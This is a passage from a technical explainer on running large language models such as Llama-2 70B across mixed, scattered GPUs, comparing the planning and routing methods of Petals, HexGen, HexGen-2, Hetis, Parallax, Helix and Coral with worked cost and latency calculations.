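# Serving large language models on mixed, scattered GPUs: HexGen and Helix

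## Why a large model is hard to split across mismatched GPUs

HexGen and Helix are research systems for running one large language model on a mixed collection of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The GPUs may differ in speed and memory, and they may sit in different cities, connected by ordinary network links. Both systems handle inference, or serving, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. *HexGen* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides the available GPUs into fixed pipelines. *Helix* (Mei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole cluster as a network with limited capacity and chooses a path through it for each request.

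Operators usually fill one data centre with identical high-end GPUs, link them with very fast connections and give each GPU an equal share of the model. This equal split stops working when the GPUs and the links between them differ.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, blocks of computation that run in a fixed order. Both teams used Llama-2 70B in their tests, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It has 80 layers and about 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

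Answering a request has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and each must go through all 80 layers before the next can start. In every layer, the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. The GPU stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token and occupies memory until the request ends. For a model the size of GPT-3, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, put the cache at 9.6 GB for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. Newer attention designs shrink it, but operators still have to leave room for it to grow because they don't know in advance how long an answer will be.

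Prefill and decode strain different parts of the GPU. In prefill, the GPU uses each reading of the parameters from memory for hundreds of tokens, so arithmetic speed matters most. In decode, it reads the same parameters again for every new token and does little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth matters most. This makes it hard to say which of two GPUs is faster. *ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's L4 as having 1.7 times the arithmetic speed of the A10G but half its memory bandwidth, so the L4 should do better at prefill and the A10G at decode. A division of layers that balances the two GPUs in one phase will leave them unbalanced in the other.

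### The memory check

A plan has to fit in memory before its speed matters. At two bytes per parameter, Llama-2 70B needs about 140 GB, more than any GPU in the table below can hold. Mei and colleagues use a rule of thumb that gives half of GPU memory to the parameters and half to the KV cache. By that rule, one replica (a complete copy of the model) needs about 280 GB.

| GPU | Memory (GB) | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Price (USD) | GPUs for one replica |
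|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 24 | 121 | 300 | about 3,000 | 12 |
| A100 | 40 | 312 | 1,555 | 10,000–15,000 | 7 |
| H100 | 80 | 989 | 3,350 | 25,000–40,000 | 4 |

The prices and replica counts come from Mei and colleagues, the arithmetic speeds from Jeong and colleagues. (The Helix paper lists double the speed for the L4 and the H100, apparently because it takes the manufacturer's figure for sparse matrices, but not for the A100. Its comparison of L4s with A100s therefore flatters the L4.)

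At these prices, twelve L4s cost about $36,000 and four H100s at least $100,000, but the L4s are slower. Reading the model's 140 GB at the L4's 300 GB per second takes 0.47 seconds, so a chain of L4s working one after another cannot give a user much more than two tokens per second. A chain of H100s could give about 24. Serving many users at once uses each reading for all of them, which raises total output but does not make any single answer faster.

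On mixed GPUs, an equal split can fail even when total memory is sufficient. Jiang and colleagues tried Llama-2 70B on three machines holding four A6000s with 48 GB each, two A5000s with 24 GB each and two A4000s with 16 GB each. An eighth of the model is 17.5 GB, which does not fit on an A4000, so the equal splits ran out of memory. The eight cards together hold 272 GB, slightly under the 280 GB of the Helix rule, but that rule is an allowance for busy service, not a physical limit. An unequal split worked because the test used one short request with a small cache.

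### The network check

There are two standard ways to divide the model, and they load the network very differently.

Tensor parallelism splits the work inside every layer. Each GPU holds a slice of the layer's parameters and computes a partial result, and the GPUs must combine these results before continuing. All the GPUs work on the same token at once, so answers come faster if the combining is quick. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a run of consecutive layers called a stage. Each stage sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage, and data crosses the network only between stages.

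The HexGen cost model allows a rough calculation of the difference. Under tensor parallelism each layer needs two combining operations, and each of those has two steps: the GPUs first exchange and add up pieces of the result, then share the finished pieces. That makes four exchanges per layer for every token. Each exchange costs at least the network's latency, the delay before data arrives. Jiang and colleagues measured delays of 40 to 150 milliseconds between regions. For two GPUs 40 milliseconds apart, splitting all 80 layers, the waiting time is

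4 exchanges × 80 layers × 0.04 s = 12.8 s per token.

A 100-token answer would take more than 21 minutes, not counting computation. If the same two GPUs each hold 40 layers in a pipeline, the activations cross the gap once, which takes 0.04 seconds. The new token must also return to the first GPU before the next one can begin, which adds a similar delay. Even inside one region, with a measured delay of 2 milliseconds, tensor parallelism would add 0.64 seconds per token, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism within a single machine.

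This result is calculated from the cost model, and the layout is too impractical to run as a test. When Jiang and colleagues compared the cost model's estimates with measured runs on much faster links, the estimates were within 10% of the benchmarks.

Bandwidth matters more in prefill than in decode. Mei and colleagues use 16 KB as the size of one token's activations in a worked example. At 0.3 gigabits per second, the speed of the slowest link in the HexGen measurements, that takes under half a millisecond to send. In prefill, the activations for a 2,000-token prompt come to about 32 MB, which would take most of a second to send over the same link.

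Pipelines suit slow networks, but only one stage can work on a given request at a time, so adding stages doesn't speed that request up. On eight GPUs with fast links, Jiang and colleagues measured 4.76 seconds to decode 64 tokens with tensor parallelism and 12.4 seconds with an eight-stage pipeline. Processing several requests at once can keep every stage busy, but the slowest stage then limits throughput, the number of requests or tokens the system handles per second.

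A planner for mixed GPUs has to decide together which GPUs share layers, which work in sequence, how many layers each stage holds, and how many replicas to build. Jiang and colleagues note that finding the best assignment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time as the pool grows. Both teams therefore put much of their effort into searching for a good assignment.

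### Why anyone mixes GPUs

Identical GPUs, which would avoid these difficulties, are often unavailable. When Mei and colleagues tried to rent GPUs on Google's cloud for their evaluation, their quota in the us-east region allowed eight A100s, eight L4s and sixteen of the older T4s, but they obtained only the sixteen T4s. In asia-southeast they got four of eight A100s, twelve of twenty-four L4s and somewhat more than twenty of thirty-two T4s. Four A100s hold 160 GB, too little for a replica of Llama-2 70B under the half-and-half rule, so they are useful for that model only in combination with other GPUs.

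GPUs were still scarce in March 2026, when Jeong and colleagues monitored spot instances in one Amazon cloud region for six days. Spot instances are spare machines that a provider rents out at discounts of up to 90% and can take back at short notice. H100s were available 28.64% of the time, and the newer B200s were never available. Mid-range GPUs were often easier to get, and were available at different hours from high-end ones, so an operator willing to use several types has a better chance of staying online. One customer's experience in two regions and six days of monitoring in a third are thin evidence about the whole market, but both show GPU shortages.

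The evidence that mixing GPUs saves money is less consistent. *Coral* (2026) looks for the cheapest way to run prefill for a 235-billion-parameter model within a latency limit of 1.8 seconds, and finds that adding mid-range GPUs improves cost efficiency as well as easing the shortage. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) gives a more modest estimate for a simpler kind of mixing, in which cheap GPUs answer short requests and expensive ones answer long requests, with no replica spread over both. On one workload, this cut the yearly bill from $232,000 to $212,000, or 9%. On another, with prompts of up to 65,000 tokens, a mix of A10Gs and A100s would have been 11% cheaper but could not meet the half-second latency target, because prefill alone took the A100s between 0.7 and 2.8 seconds. No number of extra A100s would have fixed that. Whether a mix saves money therefore depends on the requests and the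 latency target as well as on GPU prices.

### Petals, the volunteer predecessor

Petals, a predecessor of HexGen and Helix, worked without a central plan. In *PETALS*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) wanted to let people without a data centre run models of more than 100 billion parameters by pooling their GPUs over the internet. Each volunteer's machine, the server, holds as many consecutive layers as its memory allows. The user's computer, the client, sends activations along a chain of servers that together hold the whole model.

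Servers choose which layers to hold greedily. Each server lists its layers and speed in a directory that the participants maintain jointly. A new server uses the directory to find the run of layers with the lowest throughput, and loads those. Each server periodically checks whether switching to other layers would substantially raise total throughput, and switches if it would. Each client measures the delay to nearby servers and picks the chain of servers it estimates will be fastest.

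Volunteers also switch their machines off without warning, which erases the KV cache stored on them. The client therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. When a server drops out, the client sends that history to a replacement, which rebuilds the cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a small model with four stages, making 1% of transfers fail. Their method generated 2.17 tokens per second on sequences of 1,024 tokens, while the ordinary method of restarting after each failure did not finish within an hour. Without failures, the ordinary method was faster, at 15.5 tokens per second against 10.7.

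They also ran Llama-2 70B on three T4s, with the parameters compressed to four bits each, which shrank the model to about 35 GB. It produced 2.29 tokens per second on a fast network and 1.57 when the round trip took 100 milliseconds. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made no difference to short sequences. The slower network added 0.2 seconds per token, which matches four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds (one from the client to the first server, two between servers, and one back to the client). This is good evidence for the hop-counting above. These speeds are slow for a commercial chatbot, but the alternative for someone with a single small GPU was to load the layers in turn from ordinary computer memory, which gave 0.139 tokens per second.

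Each server and client in Petals makes its own decisions, so there is no overall plan that accounts for all the GPUs in the pool and the links between them. Mei and colleagues regard this as effective for volunteers but wasteful when the operator knows the machines in advance. On one set of rented GPUs, Jiang and colleagues found that HexGen could handle up to ten times the request rate of Petals. That test compared two complete systems, so planning may not account for the entire gap.

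In exchange, Petals doesn't need a list of machines or an owner's permission. Its hardware and control are both decentralized. HexGen and Helix also use dispersed hardware, but a central machine, the coordinator, assigns the requests.

It is unclear whether the public Petals network still works in 2026, and the signs are poor. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to September 2024. SourcePulse's *petals* page rates the maintainers as inactive and shows no new issues or proposed changes over one month. The package's page on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, still invites users to connect to the public network, but that invitation is old and doesn't show that volunteers still host a complete model. *Serving Chain-structured Jobs with Large Memory Footprints* (2026) uses a modified version of the Petals code to test new placement methods on nine emulated servers,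 all of them slices of three A100s in one machine.

More recent work on pooling also looks beyond volunteers. In *OpenTela*, Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also wrote the HexGen paper, turn to "sovereign AI" initiatives, which want to serve models on infrastructure they control. Much of that infrastructure, they say, was built for batch jobs rather than for a service that must answer at any hour. For home machines, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose paying the owners. A paid owner can profit by secretly running a smaller model than the customer ordered, a problem Petals had to a lesser degree. They point to BeeNet, a live network of this kind, where all 32 of their trial requests in October 2026 succeeded. The trial provides little evidence of how well scattered home machines would serve, because every reply carried the same hardware label.

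## HexGen: dividing the GPUs into fixed pipelines

Jiang and colleagues explain the need for HexGen using the three machines on which equal splits of Llama-2 70B ran out of memory: one with four A6000s, one with two A5000s and one with two A4000s.

Two unequal layouts fit in memory but ran slowly. One was a chain of eight single-GPU stages, with more layers on the more capable cards. Each request had to pass through all eight GPUs in turn. The other had two stages, with 56 layers on the A6000s and 24 on the remaining four cards. Those four cards were in two machines, so tensor parallelism made them exchange results over the network in each of the 24 layers.

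HexGen makes each machine one stage. The A6000s take 48 layers, the A5000s 20 and the A4000s 12, and the GPUs in each machine split every layer assigned to it (tensor degrees of 4, 2 and 2). At about 1.75 GB per layer, that puts 21 GB of parameters on each A6000, 17.5 GB on each A5000 and 10.5 GB on each A4000. Tensor parallelism stays inside the machines, and only activations cross the network. This layout was about twice as fast as one alternative and 19 times as fast as the other.

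Standard serving software could not run such a layout, because it required every stage to have the same number of layers and the same tensor degree. Unequal stages also complicate the handover, since four GPUs may have to pass their result to two. In each stage, HexGen picks the GPU with the lowest delay to the neighbouring stages as the leader. The leader sends the activations to the next stage's leader, which copies them to the other GPUs in its stage.

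### How the planner searches

With a large pool, the planner must also decide how many pipelines to build and which GPUs go into each. It searches the plans that fit within each GPU's memory for the one with the highest expected SLO attainment, the share of requests that finish within a set deadline.

The planner starts its search by sorting the GPUs into well-connected groups, based on the measured latency and bandwidth between them. It does this with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each group is a candidate pipeline, which keeps most of the slow links between regions out of the pipelines.

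Within a group, the planner has to decide which GPUs form which stage. Let F(j, G) be the shortest time in which a set of GPUs G can run the first j stages for one request. Then

F(j, G) = min over D of [ F(j − 1, G − D) + compute(D) + communicate(D) ]

where D is the set of GPUs that stage j takes out of G. The best plan for three stages, for example, combines a choice for the third stage with the best plan for the first two on the remaining GPUs. The planner stores each value of F so that it never has to work it out twice, a technique called dynamic programming. The compute term covers reading the stage's parameters from memory for every output token, plus the arithmetic. The communicate term covers the exchanges inside the stage and the transfer between stages, over the fastest link between them. If the layers do not fit on D, the cost is infinite.

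All the GPUs in D must be of the same type and in the same machine, which makes the search much smaller. GPUs of one type become interchangeable, so the planner only has to track how many of each type it has used. For the eight GPUs above, there are 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 combinations of counts, compared with 2⁸ = 256 subsets of GPUs. For eight GPUs each of two types, there are 81 combinations, compared with 65,536 subsets.

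F sums the stage times, so it favours the pipeline that finishes a single request soonest. An operator who wants to keep a pipeline full of requests would care more about the slowest stage.

The planner starts with equal numbers of layers in each stage, runs the dynamic programme, and then reassigns the layers in proportion to each stage's total memory. This is a rough rule, and on the three machines above it would give about 57, 14 and 9 layers instead of 48, 20 and 12.

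To improve on the initial groups, the planner uses a genetic algorithm, which changes a set of plans and keeps the better ones. It can merge two groups, split one in half, or move a GPU from one group to another (called a "swap" in the paper). It immediately discards any group whose memory cannot hold the parameters. For the rest, it reruns the dynamic programme and uses a simulator from AlpaServe, an earlier serving system, to model requests arriving at random times. The simulated SLO attainment is the plan's score.

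The search took 2.1 minutes for a pool of 58 GPUs and 1.5 minutes for a pool of 30. The simulator predicted SLO attainment of 92% and 82% for the two plans, and the measured figures were 94% and 86%. The predictions were close enough to trust the simulator's scores, at least for the short requests in this test.

### Fifty-eight cheap GPUs against sixteen A100s

For the main comparison, Jiang and colleagues rented sixteen 40 GB A100s from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, for $65.54 an hour. For $65.04 an hour they rented 58 GPUs of four cheaper types from FluidStack, a smaller cloud provider, in Iceland, Norway, Nevada and Illinois. The A100s held four replicas of Llama-2 70B and the mixed GPUs held twelve:

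| Region | GPUs in each replica | Replicas | GPUs in each stage | Memory per replica (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 8 × 3090 Ti | 2 | 4, 4 | 192 |
| Norway | 6 × 3090 Ti, in two machines | 1 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 144 |
| Nevada | 8 × A5000 | 1 | 4, 4 | 192 |
| Illinois | 3 × A6000 | 4 | 2, 1 | 144 |
| Illinois | 2 × A6000 and 2 × A5000 | 2 | 2, 2 | 144 |
| Illinois | 2 × A40 and 2 × A5000 | 2 | 2, 2 | 144 |

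The requests were chatbot prompts with answers of 32 to 128 tokens. HexGen met deadlines up to 2.3 times tighter than the A100s could (1.5 times on average) and handled up to 4 times the request rate (twice on average). With only the 30 GPUs in Iceland, Norway and Nevada, which cost $29.60 an hour, it still performed about as well as the A100s. Unequal stages contributed to these results. On average, HexGen handled 1.5 times the request rate of a version restricted to equal stages.

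Most of the advantage seems to come from cheap memory. The 58 GPUs have 1,872 GB, 2.9 times the A100s' 640 GB, so HexGen built three times as many replicas. Eight of its twelve replicas contain only one type of GPU, so the problem that makes HexGen interesting, combining different GPUs in one replica, arose in only four.

The replicas also have little spare memory. Nine of them have 144 GB each, which leaves about 4 GB for KV caches and everything else once the parameters are loaded. By the Helix paper's rule of thumb, each would need 280 GB. HexGen could run with so little memory because the answers were short and each replica handled few requests at once. Long conversations or large batches would soon fill the remaining space.

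### Does the saving come from mixing GPUs?

The two setups were rented from different providers, so the comparison reflects differences in provider pricing as well as in GPUs. AWS charged about $4.10 per A100 per hour. *Demystifying Cost-Efficiency in LLM Serving over Heterogeneous GPUs* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists a rented A100 with twice the memory at $1.75. At that price, $65 an hour would pay for 37 A100s with 2,960 GB of memory in total, far more than HexGen's mixed pool had. A100 prices probably fell between the two studies, so the price gap in 2023 may have been smaller. Still, HexGen's advantage came partly from FluidStack being cheaper than AWS.

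Batching, or processing many users' requests together, is a bigger problem for the headline result because it greatly raises the output of a single replica. HexGen had no advanced batching, and the A100s in the main test presumably lacked it too, since they ran essentially the same engine. That gave an advantage to the side with three times as many replicas. When Jiang and colleagues instead ran the A100s with Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference (TGI), a serving system with advanced batching, HexGen could meet deadlines at most 1.25 times tighter and handled about the same request rate. They fairly point out that HexGen would also gain from batching, but its tightly packed replicas would have little memory for it.

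The test is also less decentralized than it looks. The planner avoided the slow links between regions, so each replica stayed within one region and processed its requests there. The slowest link within any replica connected two machines in the same region, with a delay of about 2 milliseconds. This design is sensible, given the 12.8 seconds per token calculated above for tensor parallelism between regions, but it amounts to four regional services with a shared planner, all rented by one customer. The team dropped "Decentralized" from the title between the second and third preprint versions. The abstract that Jiang and colleagues published at the ICML conference in 2024 calls the setting "cross-datacenter", which describes the experiment better.

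HexGen looks much better than Petals, where each server picks its own layers. On the 30 cheaper GPUs, it met deadlines up to 3.5 times tighter, in addition to the tenfold request rate already mentioned. Because Petals was built for machines that come and go, the team also tested the loss of four GPUs. HexGen reran its search in under 30 seconds, lost little performance under the new plan and stayed well ahead of Petals.

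Those 30 seconds cover only the search. GPUs assigned new layers must also load them, and the paper doesn't report how long that takes. Copying all 140 GB of parameters at 5 gigabits per second, the speed measured within a region, would take almost four minutes. Keeping copies on local disks would shorten this, and a small change of plan may move only some of the layers. The test still shows that HexGen can recover from an occasional departure, but not that users would barely notice one or that the system could cope with volunteers leaving every few minutes.

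### HexGen-2: separate GPUs for prefill and decode

*HexGen-2* (Jiang, Yan and Yuan, 2025), the successor to HexGen, tests the cost claim more cleanly. It compares 20 mixed GPUs (H100s, A100s, L40s and A6000s) with eight H100s, all rented from the same provider, RunPod.

HexGen-2 assigns prefill and decode to different replicas. When they share a GPU, a long prompt delays requests that are already decoding. The two phases also benefit from different settings. In a test on one A100 with a smaller model, batching stopped improving prefill at about 2,048 tokens, while decode throughput kept rising with batch size. Separating the phases means the prefill replica must send the whole KV cache to the decode replica, which is far more data than the activations for one token.

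The planner therefore has to put prefill and decode replicas where the links between them are fast. It first cuts the pool into groups with roughly equal memory and good internal connections, then labels each group as prefill or decode to maximize the bandwidth between the two kinds. It then treats the replicas and links as pipes with limited capacity and calculates the maximum flow, which is the most requests per unit of time that can get through. If some pipes are full while others have room, it swaps GPUs between groups and tries again. In the team's tests, this took 90 to 120 seconds, and the resulting plans averaged 1.8 times the throughput of plans found by random swaps or HexGen's genetic algorithm. For 320 GPUs, the search took 48 minutes.

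The results for Llama-2 70B, in tokens per second, include those for DistServe and vLLM running on the H100s. DistServe also separates prefill and decode, and vLLM is a widely used open-source server.

| System | Hourly cost | Long prompt, short answer | Long prompt, long answer | Short prompt, long answer | Short prompt, short answer | Online test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexGen-2, mixed GPUs | $28.80 | 157 | 448 | 689 | 570 | 350 |
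| HexGen, mixed GPUs | $28.80 | 123 | 375 | 492 | 407 | 259 |
| DistServe, 8 H100s | $29.52 | 128 | 368 | 553 | 291 | 251 |
| vLLM, 8 H100s | $29.52 | 97 | 437 | 563 | 270 | 256 |

In the online test, where requests arrive over time, the original HexGen produced 259 tokens per second on the mixed GPUs, essentially the same as the 256 vLLM produced on the H100s. HexGen was well ahead on short prompts with short answers and behind on long answers. The first paper's fourfold advantage does not reappear when both sides use the same provider and the identical GPUs run good software.

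HexGen-2 does better, with 37% more than vLLM in the online test. With its budget cut to $20.50 an hour, it roughly matched DistServe on the H100s. These results may come partly from its planner rather than the mixed hardware. On four identical H100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, HexGen-2 produced 730 tokens per second on short requests, compared with 553 for DistServe. A test of HexGen-2 running Llama-2 70B on the eight H100s would help separate the two effects, but there isn't one. The newest system in the line, *HexGen-3* (2026), adds autoscaling, which adjusts the resources for each phase separately as traffic changes.

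### Choosing the GPUs as well as the layout

HexGen works with a pool of GPUs that has already been chosen, while the 2025 cost study by Jiang and colleagues covers which GPUs a customer should rent. The study compares a mixed fleet with fleets of only H100s, only A6000s or only 4090s, all tuned by the same planner and running the same vLLM software. This makes its baselines the fairest in this group of papers.

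Different GPUs suited different requests. For a 70-billion-parameter model, H100s and A100s gave the best value on long prompts with short answers, where arithmetic speed matters. A40s, A6000s and L40s were better value when answers were long, because they offer 1.8 times the memory and 1.2 times the memory bandwidth per dollar. Choosing the right GPU for each model and kind of request improved cost-efficiency by up to 2.27 times.

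Mixed fleets that exploited these differences achieved up to 41% more throughput than single-type fleets for the same money. The average gain was 20% or 25% (the paper gives both figures), which is useful but much smaller than HexGen's headline numbers. The gain also shrank as the budget grew, from about 30% at $5 an hour to 15% at $60. The team limited the mixed fleets to GPUs that were available to rent, so at higher budgets they had to include unsuitable ones, but it assumed an unlimited supply for the single-type fleets. Real customers would face shortages of H100s too, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of mixing at larger budgets.

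HexGen performed 29% worse than the new planner, on average, with an even mix of six GPU types. With the best mix, it was still 14% behind because it does not send long and short requests to the replicas that suit them. In tests with parts of the new planner switched off, replacing its choice of GPUs with an even mix reduced throughput by 20% on average. Sending requests to replicas in simple rotation reduced throughput by 29%, and using the same tensor-parallel layout everywhere reduced it by 33%. Renting the right mix therefore helps, but an operator can lose more than that gain by laying out the model badly or ignoring the differences between requests.

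### The limits of a fixed pipeline

A fixed division of layers also fixes how much memory is available for KV caches on each GPU. *Hetis* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small model on an 80 GB A100 and a 24 GB 3090. Balancing the two by decode speed puts nearly 40% of the model and its caches on the 3090. When the 3090 runs out of memory, the system has to stop accepting requests, although the A100 still has 44.1 GB free.

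A single division also doesn't account for how much an older GPU's disadvantage varies between tasks. In one test, a P100 was 24.5 times slower than an A100 in prefill but only 7.9 times slower in decode. The gap is narrowest in attention, the step that compares a token with the cached results for earlier ones. Hetis therefore uses weak GPUs only for attention during decode and leaves the heavy arithmetic to the stronger ones. It also sets each GPU's share of the attention work separately for each request. On four A100s, four 3090s and four P100s, it sustained up to 1.33 times HexGen's request rate.

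Those machines shared a local network running at 100 gigabits per second. Hetis needs a similar network because data must travel to the attention GPUs and back in every layer. With a delay of 40 milliseconds each way, 80 layers would take 6.4 seconds per token, which is half the figure for full tensor parallelism but still too slow to be usable. Hetis therefore improves on HexGen in a mixed data centre, but not when the GPUs are in different cities.

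Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, deal with slower networks. Two of them, including the lead author of HexGen, also worked on the earlier system. Parallax keeps each replica within a region and tries to use few stages, since each one adds a network delay. It scores a plan with k replicas as

k^α / (T + n × r)

where T is the average computing time, n the average number of stages per replica, r the delay between stages, and α a setting for how much extra replicas count. It then chooses a chain of GPUs for each request, using speeds and delays that the GPUs publish every second or two. A chain can combine stages from different replicas as long as it covers every layer once and in order. A request can thus avoid a busy GPU, which is impossible in HexGen once the coordinator has assigned it to a pipeline.

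The test used five machines with RTX 5090s and two with RTX 4090s, about 10 milliseconds apart, running a 32-billion-parameter model. In the best case for Parallax, it completed 0.40 requests per second and HexGen completed 0.11. Across all the tests, Parallax averaged 1.58 times HexGen's throughput. In one test with a compressed version of the model, Parallax completed 0.43 requests per second and HexGen completed 0.33.

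Tong and colleagues describe the machines as volunteer nodes, but they provisioned them in data centres, so the test didn't include home connections or owners who switch their machines off. The reported average latency of 37.6 milliseconds for a complete answer is not credible when every token has to cross links with a 10-millisecond delay, so either the unit or the definition must be wrong. HexGen was the only baseline, and Parallax differs from it in both where it places layers and how it routes requests, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing a path for each request.

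## Helix: placing layers and routing requests by maximum flow

Helix plans layer placement and request paths together. It looks for the placement that lets the cluster process the most tokens per second, then sends requests along the paths found in that calculation. Parallax, a newer system, can route a request around a busy GPU, but it places the layers first and looks for paths afterwards.

### The cluster as a graph

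In the Helix preprint, Mei, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) treat the cluster as a network of pipes. Tokens flow out of the coordinator, through machines that together hold all the layers, and back to the coordinator. Each machine is one pipe, or in graph terms, an edge between an entry point and an exit point. Its capacity is the number of tokens it can process per second with the layers it holds, so a machine has more capacity when it holds fewer layers.

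Each network link is also a pipe. Its capacity is its bandwidth divided by the data it must carry for one token. At 16 KB of activations per token, a link of 100 megabits per second can carry

100,000,000 ÷ (16 × 1,024 × 8) ≈ 763 tokens per second.

Links to and from the coordinator carry only the tokens themselves, a few bytes each, and are rarely the bottleneck.

Suppose machine A holds the first half of a model and can process 1,000 tokens per second. Machines B and C each hold the second half; B can process 600 tokens per second and C can process 300. A reaches B over the 100-megabit link, which can carry 763 tokens per second, and C over a much faster one. Both B and C can therefore run at full capacity, so the maximum flow is 900 tokens per second, and B should get two requests for every one that goes to C.

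If the link to B slows to 20 megabits per second, it can carry only 153 tokens per second. The total falls to about 453, and C should now get about twice as many requests as B, although B is the faster machine.

With a link that slow, a different placement might be better. This example assumes that the model has 80 layers and that a machine's speed is inversely proportional to the number of layers it holds. B could hold the whole model and produce 300 tokens per second alone. A could take 62 layers and C the other 18, adding about 645 tokens per second for a total of about 945, with no traffic on the slow link. But B may not have enough memory for the whole model, and then the planner has to use the slow link or leave B idle. Helix has to weigh memory, computing speed and bandwidth together for every machine in the cluster.

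### Searching for the placement

Calculating the maximum flow is easy once the layers are placed. Finding the best placement is much harder. Helix does this with mixed-integer linear programming, a general method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

For each machine i, the solver chooses s(i), the number of layers that come before its first one, and how many layers it holds. A set of yes-or-no variables b(i, n) records the second choice: b(i, n) is 1 if the machine holds n layers and 0 otherwise. The machine's run of layers then ends at e(i), which is s(i) plus that number. For each link from machine i to machine j, the solver chooses the flow f(i, j) and a yes-or-no variable d(i, j) for whether requests may use the link at all. Five groups of constraints tie these variables together:

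| Constraint | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | the b(i, n) of each machine add up to 1, and e(i) is at most 80 | Each machine holds one unbroken run of layers |
| Flow conservation | flow into i = flow out of i | Every token that enters a machine leaves it |
| Machine speed | flow through i ≤ sum of b(i, n) × T(i, n) | No machine exceeds its measured speed T for the number of layers it holds |
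| Valid links | d(i, j) = 1 only if s(j) ≤ e(i) < e(j) | The next machine holds the next layer the request needs |
| Link speed | f(i, j) ≤ d(i, j) × S(i, j) | No link exceeds its capacity S, and unusable links carry nothing |

The solver maximizes the total flow out of the coordinator. A machine's speed does not change linearly with its number of layers, but the b variables keep the problem linear by having the solver pick one entry from a list of measured speeds.

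The condition for valid links also allows what the team calls partial inference. If A holds layers 1 to 40 and B holds layers 31 to 80, A can pass a request to B, which skips the ten layers already computed and starts at layer 41. The layer ranges on different machines can overlap, so the solver doesn't have to cut the model at the same points for every machine. In HexGen's fixed pipelines, each stage has to start where the previous one ends.

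Twenty-four machines have 552 possible one-way links between them, each with its own yes-or-no variable, so the solver can't try every combination. Helix shortens the search by dropping some slow links from the graph and by starting from plans that simpler methods produce. It can also compare a plan's output with an upper limit, the output the cluster would have if every GPU were always busy. In the three-machine example that limit is 950 tokens per second, so the plan with 945 could be improved by at most 5.

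### How good are the plans?

With unlimited time, a solver of this kind finds the best plan and proves that no better one exists. In a test with 10 machines, it found the best plan in under five minutes but needed more than an hour to prove that it was the best. Mei and colleagues stopped larger searches after four hours, so their plans for 24 and 42 machines are the best the solver found in that time, and nobody has proved them optimal. The small test suggests that the solver finds good plans early and spends most of the remaining time on the proof.

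Even a proven optimum is optimal only for the graph, which leaves out several things that matter in practice. The graph gives each machine a single speed, although prefill and decode run best on different GPUs. It also ignores link delay, so a high-bandwidth link with a 50-millisecond delay has the same capacity as one with the same bandwidth and no delay.

Ignoring delay is reasonable when calculating throughput, as long as enough requests are in progress to keep the machines busy, but those requests need memory. Suppose the three-machine cluster produces 900 tokens per second and each token takes 0.1 seconds to make a full pass through the machines. Since a request can have only one token in progress during decode, 90 requests must be running at once. A network delay of 40 milliseconds in each direction raises the time to 0.18 seconds and the number of requests to 162. For Llama-2 70B,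 the KV cache of a 1,000-token request takes about 0.33 GB, so the 72 extra requests need about 24 GB, the entire memory of an L4.

*Coral*, a later system by several of the same researchers, including Mei, challenges Helix's plans most directly. It serves the same 70-billion-parameter class of model on Helix's largest test cluster, which has 64 GPUs across 42 machines: four A100s, six V100s, sixteen L4s and thirty-eight T4s. Coral uses the A100s for prefill, divides the L4s and T4s into three independent groups for decode, and leaves all six V100s and one T4 idle. In simulation, this cost 21% less than Helix and gave 26% more throughput.

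Helix can divide a cluster into independent groups, since a plan may leave any link unused. But its graph can't represent separate machines for prefill and decode, and it doesn't account for the money saved by idling a GPU. Coral's advantage probably comes from these differences as well as from the smaller groups. Some of the gap could also come from comparing results from Coral's simulator with the figures that Mei and colleagues published from theirs. Still, Coral's plan produces more with seven fewer GPUs, which is good evidence that Helix's plan was well short of the best.

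Four hours of planning is acceptable for a cluster that stays the same for weeks, but far too long for rented machines that come and go. Coral avoids this delay by working out placements for thousands of small groups of machines in advance. When demand or supply changes, it only has to choose among those placements, which takes seconds or at most a couple of minutes.

### Sending requests along the paths

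Once the placement is fixed, the coordinator uses the flows as routing weights. When a request arrives, it picks machines one at a time, each able to continue from where the previous one stopped, until the path covers all the layers. It makes each choice by weighted round-robin, which rotates through the options but picks those with more flow more often. With weights of 600 for B and 300 for C, B gets two of every three requests in a steady pattern. Random choice with the same weights would give the same average, but would sometimes send B a burst of requests while C waited.

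A request keeps its path until the answer is complete, because the machines on that path hold its KV cache. If several long conversations land on one machine, their caches can fill its memory even though the average flow is within its capacity. The coordinator therefore estimates how much cache each machine is holding and temporarily removes any machine near its limit from the rotation.

### Twenty-four real machines

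Mei and colleagues tested a working version of Helix on 24 machines in one cloud region, with four A100s, eight L4s and twelve T4s. The requests followed a Microsoft Azure record of real conversations, with prompts averaging 763 tokens and answers averaging 232. The answers were considerably longer than those in the HexGen test and needed more memory. The published test code loads dummy parameters instead of a trained model, which doesn't affect the speed measurements.

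The Helix paper compares its system with two simpler methods. One is adapted from Swarm, a system designed for training models over slow networks. This method splits the model into equal stages, spreads the machines across them, and sends each request to a random machine in the next stage, favoring faster ones. Each stage has to fit on the weakest GPU. Under the half-and-half memory rule, a T4 has room for four layers of Llama-2 70B and an A100 has room for eleven, but the A100 also gets four.

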